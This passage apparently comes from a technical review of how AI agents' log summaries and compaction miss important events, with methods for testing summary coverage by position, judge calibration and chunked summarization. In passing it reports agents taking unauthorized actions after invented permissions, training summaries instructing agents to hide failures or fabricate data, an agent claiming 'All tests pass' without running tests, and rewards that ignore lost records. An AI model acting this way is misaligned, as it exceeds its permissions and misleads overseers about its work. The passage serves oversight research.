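Chu then restarted agents from the moment of compaction, with the false sentences replaced by neutral filler. Replacing invented permissions cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and agents with their full history took none. Chu pooled these results after seeing them, and the whole improvement came from one model. For invented restrictions, the planned test found no clear effect. Agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original sentences and 119 with the filler.

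Chu also cites an OpenAI report on compaction summaries written during training, some of which contained instructions to hide failures or make up missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's. An agent that followed these instructions would leave a misleading record even if its summaries preserved every fact.

### Why good scores can hide a poor record

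Most of these studies measure whether an agent can continue its task, or whether it still has the facts and rules it needs. None of them tests whether a person could learn from the summaries what went wrong. An agent can continue its task even when its summaries don't explain what went wrong, because its earlier work is still saved in files.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how much an agent's files can make up for what a summary leaves out. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts and interrupted a successful run of each. One of 12 models then compressed the history to about a tenth of its length, and an agent resumed from the same point. On average across the 12 models, it finished 56.7% of the tasks. With summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12, it finished 68.5%. The agent could take only as many further actions as the original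 run had used, so unneeded steps could also have made it fail, even with a good summary.

The table gives average success rates for two kinds of task. In the last column, the agent had the files from the interrupted run but no summary or other history.

| Point of interruption | Web search | Coding | Coding without a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the run | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
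| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

Agents did worse at web search when interrupted later, since most of their findings exist only in their history. In coding, they did better after later interruptions, since more of the work was already in the files. Even without a summary, coding agents finished 71.9% of the tasks interrupted at the three-quarter mark. Such an agent could pass every test with almost no record of how most of the code was written.

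Compaction prompts and training also favor summaries that help the agent continue over summaries that record what happened. *CompAct-Bench* uses a prompt that explicitly requests text to help the agent continue rather than a retrospective summary. *RECAP* (2026) points out that when training rewards only the success of the whole task, it supervises the summaries only indirectly. If the migration agent earns its reward when the checks pass, forgetting the join does not reduce that reward.

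Even a serious failure of compaction can be hard to see in the results. *T1* (2026) describes training in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed, leaving agents with a short fragment of their history. The agents repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Training still produced runs and rewards, and the extra turns could have been mistaken for useful work.

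If the full log is still in storage, the final report can be written from it instead of from these summaries. Rereading the log at every step would be too expensive, but writing the report requires only one reading. At the prices Tirmazi and colleagues quote for Claude Fable 5, reading all 300,000 tokens of the migration log would cost about $3.

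## How to test whether a summary covers key events wherever they occur

Writing the final report from the full log avoids losses from compaction, but the summarizer can still leave out the join at call 140. A team can measure how often this happens by inserting an event that readers need to know about at several depths in logs, summarizing each version, and checking how each summary covers the event. The hard parts are moving the event without changing anything else and collecting enough logs to distinguish a real effect from noise.

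### Choosing the events

The test should use events that would change the reader's decision. For the migration, the team might choose the lost customers, a backup the agent deleted, or a password it copied into a public file. Before generating any summaries, someone should write down, for each event, what happened, which figures matter and what the reader should do about it. Otherwise the team may be tempted to accept whatever the summaries contain.

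User complaints are a good source of key events to test for. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 100 SWE-chat sessions in which a user had objected to an agent's decision, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup. They cut each log off before the objection, then recorded the decision, the smallest set of log entries that reveals it, and how critical it was.

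They also planted quiet errors in the code of 100 other projects, five in each. One change made a scoring program accept answers with a similar meaning, although its documentation required an exact match. A change qualified only if the project's existing tests still passed and a new test of the changed behavior failed. The equivalent for the migration is an error that passes the agent's own checks but fails a comparison of the two customer counts.

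### Moving an event without breaking the log

Position is easy to vary when the input is a set of separate documents. Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of a Haystack*, generated ten collections of about 100 news articles or conversations, averaging 93,000 tokens per collection. They planted specific facts, each in at least five documents, and asked models to summarize the facts on one subtopic and cite their sources. For three models, they also arranged the documents with the relevant ones first, last or in random order. The scores below, out of 100, combine coverage of the facts and citation quality.

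| Model | Relevant documents first | Relevant documents last | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.8 | 24.1 | 11.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.4 | 28.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.1 | 38.9 | 37.9 |

All three models did worst when the documents were in random order, but this doesn't show that they handle the middle of the input poorly, because random order also scatters the relevant documents. The score also combines coverage with citations, so position could have affected the citations but not the choice of facts. In the main experiment, Claude 3 Opus scored 76.2 for coverage but only 22.3 for citations.

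The steps of a log depend on each other, so a team can't shuffle them like this. If the team moved the join from call 140 to call 5, the agent would join tables it had not yet inspected. A model might then mention the join just because it looked out of place.

A team can change an event's position in a log while keeping its original neighbors by adding harmless calls before or after them. Suppose the core of a log has 60 calls, with the event at the 30th, and the team adds 240 harmless calls. If all of these come after the core, the event is at call 30, or 10% of the way through. If 120 come on each side, it is at call 150 (50%), and if all 240 come before the core, it is at call 270 (90%). Each version contains the same 300 calls.

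The added steps must not change the database or reveal the row counts. They should also look like real work. If they are all directory listings, the core will stand out at any depth and the test will underestimate position bias. A complete, unrelated subtask, such as migrating the product catalog, makes better padding. The team should run these steps so that their outputs are genuine, then adjust the timestamps to fit the new order.

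If the core contains both customer counts, the distance between them stays the same as the core moves. A team can vary that distance in a separate experiment.

*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes another approach, which is to restart the agent at a random step and instruct it to make a particular kind of error. The later steps then follow naturally from the error. But each position produces a different log, and the researchers kept only the runs that failed. An agent has more time to repair an early error, so the early errors that remain may be harder to notice than the late ones. Padding is less realistic but gives a cleaner comparison between positions.

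### Controls

Each log should come in four versions, and each version should appear at every position.

| Version | Content of the log | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet error | The join drops 10,000 customers and prints a plain row count | Coverage of an event that looks normal |
| Conspicuous error | The same join also prints a warning about 10,000 unmatched customers | The effect of a visible warning |
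| Repaired error | The agent notices the shortfall and rebuilds the table | Whether summaries distinguish repaired errors from lasting ones |
| No error | Every customer has a region, and the join keeps all 500,000 | How often summaries report a loss that never happened |

Without the last version, a summarizer could score well by adding "some records may be missing" to every summary. The repaired version needs a clear rule for what counts as repaired. *HarnessBridge* (2026) has a suitable one in its instructions for grading summaries of agent histories, which count an issue as open only if no later turn resolves it. The repair adds calls, so the team should remove an equal amount of padding.

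Existing comparisons of quiet and conspicuous errors usually involve errors that differ in more than how visible they are. The hard cases in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) have less direct evidence than the easy ones, but they also tend to have longer logs. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) asked seven models to find the causes of faults in data pipelines. The models succeeded in 54% of attempts when the fault produced an error or a failing test, and in 36% when it only made a value wrong, but the faults in the two groups were different and may not have been equally difficult. Comparing two copies of the same log, one with an added warning line, avoids this problem.

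Total length must also stay fixed, since adding steps only before the event would both move it and lengthen the log. A team studying length separately has to be careful about what it removes. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) shortened inputs to a quarter of their length in two ways. On BABILong, a test that hides simple facts in long passages from books, cutting out the middle of each input lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 92% to 31%. Cutting only irrelevant text resulted in 95% accuracy, compared with 93% on the full inputs.

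The first method had deleted at least one of the facts in 99% of the samples, so the drop came from missing evidence and not from the shorter input. A team shortening the migration log should likewise remove only padding. Padding is harder to identify for summaries than for questions with known answers, because few steps in a real log are completely irrelevant to a summary.

The length of the summary should stay fixed too, because a longer summary has room for more events. Laban and colleagues controlled length well by telling models how many bullet points to write.

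### Scoring the summaries

The test should score separately whether a summary mentions the event, describes it correctly and makes its importance clear.

| Sentence in the summary | Mentioned | Correct | Importance clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Migrated the customer table; all checks pass" | No | No | No |
| "The join removed some duplicate customers" | Yes | No | No |
| "Joined customers to regions and wrote 490,000 rows" | Yes | Yes | No |
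| "The join left out 10,000 customers, so keep the old database" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three scores should be percentages of all the summaries, including those that don't mention the event. Suppose a model mentions events in the middle of the log only when they are easy to understand. Its descriptions of those events will mostly be correct, so a score based only on summaries that mention the event would overstate how well the model handles the middle.

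A test needs to give partial credit for some events. Laban and colleagues gave a summary 100 points for fully covering a fact, 50 for partly covering it and 0 for omitting it. *Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization* (You, Touileb and colleagues, 2025) uses software to identify each event's type, such as an arrest, and the people, places or things involved. The software then compares the events in a model's summary with those in human summaries or the original article.

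One study compared the events in six models' summaries with those in human summaries, using 33 Norwegian news articles with three human summaries each. The model with the highest event overlap included 85% of the event types in the human summaries but only 46% of the specific details. Two standard measures of textual similarity both ranked a different model first, one that came fifth on event overlap. Measures based on matching words or general meaning can therefore rank models differently from measures based on matching events.

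The method would need changes to work on agent logs. Its list of 34 event types comes from news and has no category for a join that loses rows. It also gives every event equal weight, so a summary could score well by covering routine events while omitting a decisive one. Checking summaries against a short list of facts for each chosen event would be simpler and more reliable.

### Coverage by position and the number of runs

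For each position p, the basic measure is

coverage(p) = (summaries that mention the event at p) / (all summaries of logs with the event at p)

The team can calculate the same share for correct descriptions and for clear importance.

The largest gap is the difference between the highest and lowest coverage across positions. As in the retrieval tests, chance inflates it. If true coverage is 80% at each of five positions and the team tests 97 separate logs at each, the largest gap will average about 9 points. A small gap can also mislead, since a summarizer that never mentions the event has a gap of zero. Xu and colleagues warn that a model can seem unbiased because its summaries are equally vague about everything. The report should therefore give coverage at every position as well as the gap.

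Suppose true coverage is 90% at the start and 75% in the middle. A standard approximation for the number of runs needed at each position is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.75)² ≈ 97

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test needs about 194 runs in total. Detecting smaller differences takes far more runs; for example, distinguishing 90% from 85% takes about 680 at each position.

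The runs have to be independent. Ninety-seven summaries of one log would mainly measure how the model handles that log. Runs of the same task are also related, even if different agents did them. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) had up to three agents answer each of 12 questions. Their significance tests grouped the results by question instead of treating each result as a separate observation.

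Testing both positions in the same log requires fewer logs. Only logs where the event appears in one summary but not the other help show which position does better. If this happens for 20% of the logs, 68 logs are enough, with two summaries each. Even if the results at the two positions were unrelated, about 100 logs would be enough instead of 194.

Testing more positions increases the number of runs needed at each one. Five positions allow ten pairwise comparisons, each of which could produce a false alarm. The simplest correction divides the accepted 5% risk of a false alarm by ten, which raises the requirement from 97 separate runs per position to 165. Arjmandi used Holm's method, which is less strict because it applies the full correction only to the strongest result and relaxes it for the rest. A team can also avoid the correction by choosing one comparison in advance, such as the middle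 against the average of the two ends.

A reasonable design has three positions and four versions, or 12 summaries per log. With paired logs, 20% disagreement and a correction for three comparisons, it needs 91 logs and 1,092 summaries. At about $3 for each reading of a 300,000-token log, the summaries would cost roughly $3,300. Preparing and checking the logs would probably cost more.

### Using a model as the judge

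People can score a few hundred summaries, but many teams will want a model to do it. GPT-4o did this fairly well in *Summary of a Haystack*. Its coverage scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human annotators' scores, compared with 0.77 between the annotators themselves. Scoring 200 summaries cost $6.90 with GPT-4o and $325 with people.

Those judges had a list of specific facts to look for. Judges do worse when they must decide whether a summary is complete. Vineis and colleagues had people and a model, Muse Spark 1.2, rate 86 written explanations of agent runs. People found that 25 lacked essential information, and Muse Spark caught only nine of these. Of the 23 explanations that a model had written directly from the log, people judged seven incomplete and Muse Spark judged none incomplete. This is consistent with the lenient judge that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found when checking agents'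 claims.

A test with planted events avoids much of this difficulty, because the judge can answer a narrow question such as "Does this summary state that the new table has fewer customers than the old one?" The judge needs only the summary and the list of facts. Giving it the whole log would be a mistake, because its own position bias could then affect the scores.

Even a fairly good judge can hide a position effect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe how errors change a score. Sensitivity is the share of summaries with the event that the judge correctly accepts, and specificity is the share without it that the judge correctly rejects. On average,

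observed coverage = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true coverage + (1 − specificity)

If the check for whether a summary covers an event has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, true coverage of 90% at one position and 75% at another is measured as 84% and 75%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 9, and the number of separate runs needed at each position to detect it rises from 97 to about 312. Dividing the observed gap by 0.6 (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) corrects its size but does not recover the lost precision.

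The correction requires people to score some of the same summaries, including enough summaries that omit the event. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten that include the event and ten that omit it, then labeling more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate wherever the event occurs in the log, so the human-scored sample should include summaries for every event position.

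### Planted and natural errors

A team can control where planted errors appear in a log, but they may be easier or harder to notice than the errors agents make on their own. Kwok and colleagues compared planted faults with faults from real user reports. GPT-5.6 Sol found the cause of 69% of the planted faults and 97% of the real ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the cause of 41% and 5%. The three models tested ranked in the same order on both sets, so planted faults may be adequate for choosing between summarizers but not for predicting how often one will fail.

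The natural and planted sets also contained different kinds of fault. In an earlier sample, almost all the natural faults were queries that ran without an error but answered a different question from the one the user asked. The planted faults included many structural problems, such as duplicate records.

*Aegis* (2025) reports more encouraging evidence about planted errors. Measured by meaning, agent logs with planted errors were about as far from a collection of real failures (0.521) as two collections of real failures were from each other (0.490). But this measure compares whole logs, and two logs can be very similar overall even if the error is obvious in one and hidden in the other.

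A sensible compromise is to measure the effect of position with planted errors, then check overall coverage on real failed runs. Natural errors alone are a poor basis for a position curve because they often cluster at one depth. In the customer-service runs that Naagarajan and Streif labeled, most errors were at the very end. *ParaRecover* (2026) combines planted and natural errors in a test of whether agents can find and correct them.

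### How close published tests come

As of December 2026, no published test appears to do all of this for agent logs. The table compares the closest designs.

| Test | Agent logs | Important content known in advance | Position varied | Written summaries scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| You and colleagues | No | No, software extracts it | No | Yes |
| Arjmandi | No | Yes | No | No |
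| Sun and colleagues, user complaints | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Vineis and colleagues | Yes | No, people judge the whole account | No | Yes |
| Salle and colleagues | Yes | Yes, three rules | No | Yes |

The complaint sessions are the closest to the right material for this test. Sun and colleagues gave models the logs and asked them to identify decisions that the user should check. Three models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 67% of sessions in the shortest third and 42% in the longest third. Longer sessions may also contain harder decisions, so length alone may not explain the drop. The request was also more specific than "Summarize this run".

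*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) provides 885 failed runs from software, computer-use and science tasks, with human-verified labels for the first mistake in each. These mistakes occur at many points in the runs. A team could use them as natural errors for the final check, though someone would still have to decide which mistakes a reader needs to know about.

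## Splitting the log and merging the summaries

If a summarizer neglects part of a long log, a team can use a program to split the log into chunks and give them to the model one at a time. In hierarchical merging, the model summarizes each chunk separately and then summarizes the summaries. In incremental updating, it keeps one summary and revises it after each chunk.

### Hierarchical merging

Ou and Lapata (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*. After the model summarizes the chunks, the program joins neighboring summaries into groups up to a length limit. The model then condenses each group into a new summary, and the two steps repeat until one summary is left.

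```
chunks = cut(log, chunk_size, overlap)
texts  = [summarize(chunk, part_length) for chunk in chunks]

while len(texts) > 1:
    groups = join_neighbors(texts, merge_limit)
    length = final_length if len(groups) == 1 else part_length
    texts  = [merge(group, length) for group in groups]

return texts[0]
```

Ou and Lapata set both the chunk size and the merge limit to 8,000 tokens. At that size, the 300,000-token migration log splits into 38 chunks of about eight calls each, and call 140 is in chunk 18. If each chunk summary has 1,000 tokens, eight fit in a merge. The 38 summaries are then merged into five, and the five into the final 400-token summary, which makes three levels of summarizing.

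These settings depend on one another. Chunk summaries of 2,000 tokens would keep more detail, but only four would fit in a merge, and the log would need a fourth level. Larger chunks would need fewer merges, but the model would have to read longer inputs again.

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens on inputs of 128,000 tokens. For summarization, the best size was between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, depending on the model. Trying each size on ten documents was enough to find one that scored within 0.01 of the best. The score ran from 0 to 1 and measured words shared with a reference summary. A team working with logs could choose a chunk size the same way, but score the summaries by how many planted events they cover.

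### Incremental updating

```
chunks  = cut(log, chunk_size, overlap)
summary = ""

for chunk in chunks:
    length  = final_length if chunk is last else running_length
    summary = revise(summary, chunk, length)

return summary
```

Ravaut and colleagues used blocks of 1,500 words, each ending with a complete sentence. In a log, the natural place to cut is after a complete tool call, so that no command is separated from its result.

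Hierarchical merging can process all the chunks at the same time, while incremental updating has to go through them in order. In return, the model has some knowledge of what came before. When it reads chunk 18 of the migration log, it also has a summary of chunks 1 to 17. (Compaction during a run works in much the same way.)

### Why a chunk gets a better reading

Call 140 is one of eight calls in its chunk, instead of one of 300 in the whole log. A chunk summary of 1,000 tokens has room for about 40 sentences, or five per call, so it will very probably mention the join. The model summarizes every part of the log this way, including the middle.

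The model may also process a shorter input better. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer inputs can lower a model's performance even when it retrieves the right evidence and the extra text contains no distractions. Splitting also reduces computation, because attention compares tokens in pairs. Reading 38 chunks separately takes about 1/38 as many comparisons as reading the whole log at once.

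### How events drop out later

An event reaches the final summary only if it survives every level. If it survives level i with probability pᵢ, its overall chance over L levels is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

If an event has a 0.8 probability of surviving each level, it survives three levels 51% of the time and four levels 41% of the time. To keep 90% of events over three levels, each level would have to keep about 96.5%.

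The probabilities are unlikely to be equal in practice. The join will probably survive into its chunk summary, but the next merge reduces about 320 sentences to 40, and the last reduces 200 to 16. Survival rates of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.65 would give the same 51%.

An average also hides differences between events. Suppose half of all events are conspicuous and always survive, while the other half are inconspicuous and survive each level with probability 0.6. The average at the first level is still 0.8. After three levels, all the conspicuous events remain, but only 22% of the inconspicuous ones do. The failed connection at call 60 probably belongs to the first group and the join to the second, so repeated merging could strengthen salience bias.

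Position bias can also return, because each merging prompt has its own beginning, middle and end. In the final merge of the migration log, the summary covering call 140 is the third of five. That prompt has only about 5,000 tokens, so the bias may be small, but the model has to discard most of the text.

Incremental updating favors recent events because earlier ones have to survive more revisions. Suppose an event enters the running summary with probability 0.8 and survives each later revision with probability 0.98. An event in the last chunk then has an 80% chance of appearing in the final summary. The join has a 53% chance because it has to survive 20 revisions, and the customer count at call 12 has a 39% chance because it has to survive 36. Real models may behave less regularly, as GPT-4o did when Wan and colleagues tested this method.

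### Errors that no single chunk reveals

Chunk 2 of the migration log contains a count of 500,000 customers, and chunk 18 contains a join that wrote 490,000 rows. Each chunk looks normal on its own, so an accurate summary of either one need not mention a problem. The error becomes visible only if both numbers are in the same prompt.

In the hierarchical procedure, the two chunks belong to different groups, so the model can't compare the numbers until the final merge. Each number must first survive two levels of summarizing. At a survival rate of 0.8 per level, both reach the final merge 41% of the time, and the model still has to detect the difference and report it. Incremental updating does somewhat better in this example. At the survival rates above, the count of 500,000 is still in the running summary 59% of the time when the model reads chunk 18. The model could then report the shortfall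 immediately, although that report would have to survive the remaining revisions.

Overlapping the chunks helps only with errors that span a short distance. If chunks have c calls and share o calls with their neighbors, two steps that are d calls apart appear together in some chunk with probability

(c − d) / (c − o)

up to a maximum of 1, and never if d is at least c. With chunks of eight calls and an overlap of one, adjacent calls always appear together, and calls four steps apart do so 57% of the time. The two customer counts are 128 calls apart, so they could share a chunk only if chunks had at least 129 calls, or about 129,000 tokens. Xu and colleagues found that an overlap of 1,000 tokens had mixed and mostly marginal effects.

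They also give a way to separate this weakness from the others. They define a system's fidelity as the share of the ideal score that it achieves, and split it into three factors:

fidelity = task × merging × reading

The task factor is the best score possible from perfect chunk outputs, as a share of the ideal score. The merging factor compares the actual merging model with the best possible one when both are given those outputs. The reading factor measures what is lost because the actual chunk outputs are imperfect. If the task factor is 0.5, better models can't raise the final score above half of the ideal. The formula is true by definition, so it doesn't predict anything by itself, but it shows which kind of loss a better model could reduce.

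Splitting worked badly in one of the six tasks, where models had to identify a speaker whose name was missing from a script. The evidence was scattered through the dialogue, and the chunk outputs didn't preserve enough of it. Splitting generally did better than one pass on summarization and questions about long texts. Those experiments used 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

The task factor depends partly on what the model is asked to extract from each chunk. When the task was to find the second-smallest number in a long list, a planning model asked for the two smallest numbers in each chunk, since asking only for the second-smallest could lose the answer. A team summarizing a migration could likewise ask for every row count and its table in each chunk, then compare all the counts in one prompt. This would probably reveal the missing customers, but the team has to know beforehand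 that row counts matter.

### Scientific papers, court cases and books

Ravaut and colleagues tested both procedures on *MiddleSum*, a set of 225 long documents in which, judging by the human summaries, the first 1,200 words contain nothing important. The scores in the table come from extracting facts from the human summary and checking whether the model's summary includes them.

| Model | One pass | Hierarchical | Incremental |
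|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 12.8 | 13.2 | 12.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 12.9 | 12.9 | 12.5 |
| XGen-7B | 12.5 | 11.7 | 11.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | 11.2 | 10.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.4 | 12.2 | 12.1 |

Splitting made little difference to the smaller models and lowered GPT-3.5's score by about a fifth. Hierarchical merging looked much better for Mistral-7B on a measure of shared word pairs, raising its score from 7.2 to 10.8. With hierarchical merging, three of the five models captured more facts from both collections of scientific papers, but all five did worse on sets of news articles. The researchers suspect that papers suit the method because they already have clear sections.

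Even the small gains may have little to do with position. The documents averaged about 11,300 tokens, but the Llama models' context windows held only 4,000 and those of XGen and Mistral 8,000. In one pass, these models never received the end of a typical document. GPT-3.5 was the only model whose window could hold the average document, and it did best in one pass.

Ou and Lapata studied much longer texts: 151 US federal court cases averaging 156,000 tokens and 194 recent books averaging 133,000. They compared summarizing in one pass, ordinary hierarchical merging, and hierarchical merging that also carries excerpts from the source through the merges. The table shows results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Precision is the share of facts in the model's summary that an expert's summary supports, and recall is the share of facts in the expert's summary that the model's summary supports.

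| Method | Legal precision | Legal recall | Book precision | Book recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 46.7% | 37.3% | 55.8% | 25.8% |
| Hierarchical merging | 57.5% | 41.5% | 59.4% | 32.7% |
| Merging with excerpts | 57.8% | 43.7% | 57.2% | 37.9% |

Merging summaries did better than summarizing in one pass on every measure. The comparison was again biased toward merging, because the one-pass version had to cut each text to 128,000 tokens, which removed at least 18% of the legal material. The cut removed less of the books on average, yet merging improved recall more for them, so some of the improvement probably came from the model reading the text better. Even the best version missed more than half of the facts in the experts' summaries.

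In one example, the one-pass summary of a romance novel never explains how the story ends. The merged summary does, but it also spends a paragraph on a phone call between the heroine and her mother, which the expert's summary leaves out. The call may have been one of the main events in its chunk, and none of the later merges removed it.

Merging can also introduce errors. Combining "built the new customer table" from one chunk summary of the migration log with "all row counts agree" from another could easily produce "migrated all customers". For the novel, 27% of the claims in the merged summary contradicted the book, compared with 20% in the one-pass summary and 18% in the merged summary with excerpts. These percentages come from a single book and only about 20 claims per summary.

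In this design, the merging prompt tells the model to take the content from the summaries and to use the excerpts only for proofreading. If the chunk summary omits the join, the model isn't supposed to restore it from an excerpt that includes it. Recall improved anyway, and Ou and Lapata suggest that the excerpts influenced which events the model chose.

### Speaking order in parliamentary debates

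Splitting can change which parts of a text a summary draws on. When Ravaut and colleagues traced the wording of Llama-2-13B's *MiddleSum* summaries back to the source, both procedures relied noticeably less on the opening than one pass did. In one pass, though, the model's context window cut off most of a typical document. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested the effect of position more directly by summarizing 50 European Parliament debates in one pass and with two hierarchical methods. In the one-level method, a model filled in a template for each speech, covering the issue, position, arguments and proposals, and then summarized all the templates together. The two-level method added a step in between, which summarized all the issues together, all the positions together, and so on.

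The researchers tested how well a summary represented each speaker by having another model reconstruct the speaker's contribution from the summary alone. They then scored how close the reconstruction was in meaning to the original speech, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the scores implied by their published regression for the first speaker, one in the middle and the last.

| Model and method | First | Middle | Last |
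|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one pass | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, one level | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5, two levels | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one pass | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one level | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, two levels | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Phi-4, one pass | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4, one level | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4, two levels | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

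Cunningham and colleagues conclude that hierarchical summarization reduces the effect of speaking order. Their results clearly support this for the two-level method, but the one-level method made the imbalance much worse for Phi-4, a small open model. The even smaller Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern. Both models had read each speech separately, so the bias must have returned when they combined the templates.

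Grouping by theme may have helped because each thematic summary can include speakers from any part of the debate, so the final prompt no longer lists them in order. The same idea could work for logs, with separate summaries for changes to data, failed commands and checks.

Coverage can become more even and still be poor. Phi-4's two-level scores are similar at every position but all low. Claude Sonnet 4's scores rose for speakers in the middle and fell for the first speaker.

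### When one pass is the better choice

Summarizing the whole log in one pass is better when it is more likely than repeated merging to keep an important event. If each of three merging levels keeps 80% of the events it receives, about 51% remain at the end, so a single pass only has to include about 51% to match that. A single pass also lets the model compare distant steps, because they are in the same input.

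Xu and colleagues prove that splitting a long enough input works better than reading it all at once, under two assumptions. The first is that the loss from a single reading grows faster than in proportion to length. The second is that the loss from each chunk, including its share of the merging, stays below a fixed limit. The proof doesn't establish how long the input has to be. Xu and colleagues saw accuracy fall rapidly beyond tens of thousands of tokens on some tasks, but the best current models retrieve planted items almost perfectly from inputs of several hundred thousand tokens. For these models, splitting might not work better until the input is well beyond 300,000 tokens.

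Other evidence favors summarizing in one pass with strong models. GPT-5 had only a mild speaking-order bias in one pass, and GPT 5.4 skipped fewer chapters of long novels than human writers did. The case for splitting is stronger with weaker models. In *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro averaged 72% on six long-context tests, while the open models compared with it averaged 46–53%. Part of this gap reflects general ability rather than how well the models handle length.

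Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Sense and Sensitivity* that leading models could reproduce code almost perfectly from any position in a long input, but understood what it does much worse when it was in the middle. A model reading the whole migration log might therefore quote the join correctly but miss that it drops customers with no region. The model could find this easier to spot when reading the join in a short chunk, even without the earlier customer count.

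None of these comparisons used agent logs, so a team should test both methods on its own logs. Summarizing in one pass is a sensible default with a strong current model and a log that fits comfortably in its context window, especially if later steps depend heavily on earlier ones. Splitting makes more sense when the log doesn't fit, when only a weaker model is available, or when the run consists of largely separate subtasks.

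When a mistake would be serious, a team can summarize the log both in one pass and by hierarchical merging. For the migration log, hierarchical merging reads the 300,000 tokens once, then writes and rereads about 43,000 tokens of intermediate summaries. If the chunk summaries include an event that the one-pass summary omits, someone can check that part of the log before the manager erases the old database.

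## Extracting evidence before writing the summary

Repeated merging loses events because the model rewrites the text at every level. Extract-then-summarize avoids this by selecting records from the log and keeping them word for word until the model writes the summary.

```
steps   = parse(log)                    # number every call and its result
chosen  = apply_rules(rules, steps)     # step numbers found by code
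chosen += propose(model, steps)         # step numbers suggested by a model
records = copy_original(steps, chosen)  # text and numbers unchanged
summary = write(model, records)         # every claim cites its steps
check_links(summary, records)
```

The model that proposes steps returns only their numbers, and a program copies the text from the log, so a bad paraphrase can't turn "490,000 rows" into "all rows" at this stage. Parsing also takes little compute. *Parsing the Stream* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a program that turned 104 megabytes of agent logs into 16,737 events in 0.4 seconds. The program also stores a digital fingerprint of each message and tool result, so anyone can check later whether the text has changed.

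### What code can find anywhere in the log

A program that looks for failed commands checks call 140 exactly as it checks call 1. It has no position bias unless someone writes one into it. But it finds only what its rules describe, and what it finds usually needs interpretation. (An exit code is the number a command returns when it finishes, with zero meaning success.)

| What code can find | What needs judgment |
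|---|---|
| Commands with a nonzero exit code | Whether the failure affected the result |
| Changed or deleted files | Whether the user wanted the change |
| Failed tests, or no test command at all | Whether the tests cover what could go wrong |
| Row counts of two tables | Whether the counts should match |

Rules can detect some missing steps. A rule that looks for a test command after the last code change would have flagged the agent that reported "All tests pass" after only searching test files. Models are bad at noticing omissions, but whoever wrote the rule has already decided what the log should contain. No such rule would have found the lodging error in the travel-planning run, because the agent misread prices that had no unit.

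Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how much extraction helps a reader. Their program condensed 12 real sessions into pages of counters, files and facts, with links to the sources. Two Claude models answered questions about the sessions, scoring 0.85 and 0.87 out of 1 with these pages and about 0.48 with the end of the raw log. The gap was widest for questions about which files the agent had used, where scores were nearly perfect with the pages and 0.13 to 0.20 without them.

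The comparison is biased toward extraction, because the raw excerpts stopped at 100,000 characters and the questions were about items that the pages list by name. It shows that code can bring early facts to a reader who can't take in the whole log, but not that the program selected the most important facts.

Code can also be wrong. In these logs, every record repeats the token count of its message, so adding up the counts across all records overstated the total by as much as 3.49 times.

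### How RCTA selects and compares records

RCTA combines a model's suggestions with original records, and it had the best scores on long failed runs in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. It diagnoses failures and doesn't write summaries, but a summarizer could select evidence in much the same way.

RCTA first cuts the log into segments, normally 32,000 characters or less, and gives the model up to five steps from the previous segment as context. The model summarizes each segment and proposes steps that may be relevant to the failure. It then arranges the summaries into an outline of the run in a separate call. At four characters per token, the migration log would need at least 38 segments and 40 model calls, including one for the final decision.

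A program then collects the proposed step numbers and fetches the original text of up to 80 steps. It also adds earlier instructions, because in a team of agents one agent may carry out another's mistake. In one software run, an instruction at step 27 called for a new parser but left out connecting it to the function that needed it, so an agent could follow the instruction exactly and still fail.

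In the final call, the model compares the selected steps with the task and the earlier instructions. It determines whether each error was already in an instruction or appeared only when an agent carried it out, then identifies the decisive error. The model still has the segment summaries and outline, but only as context for the original text.

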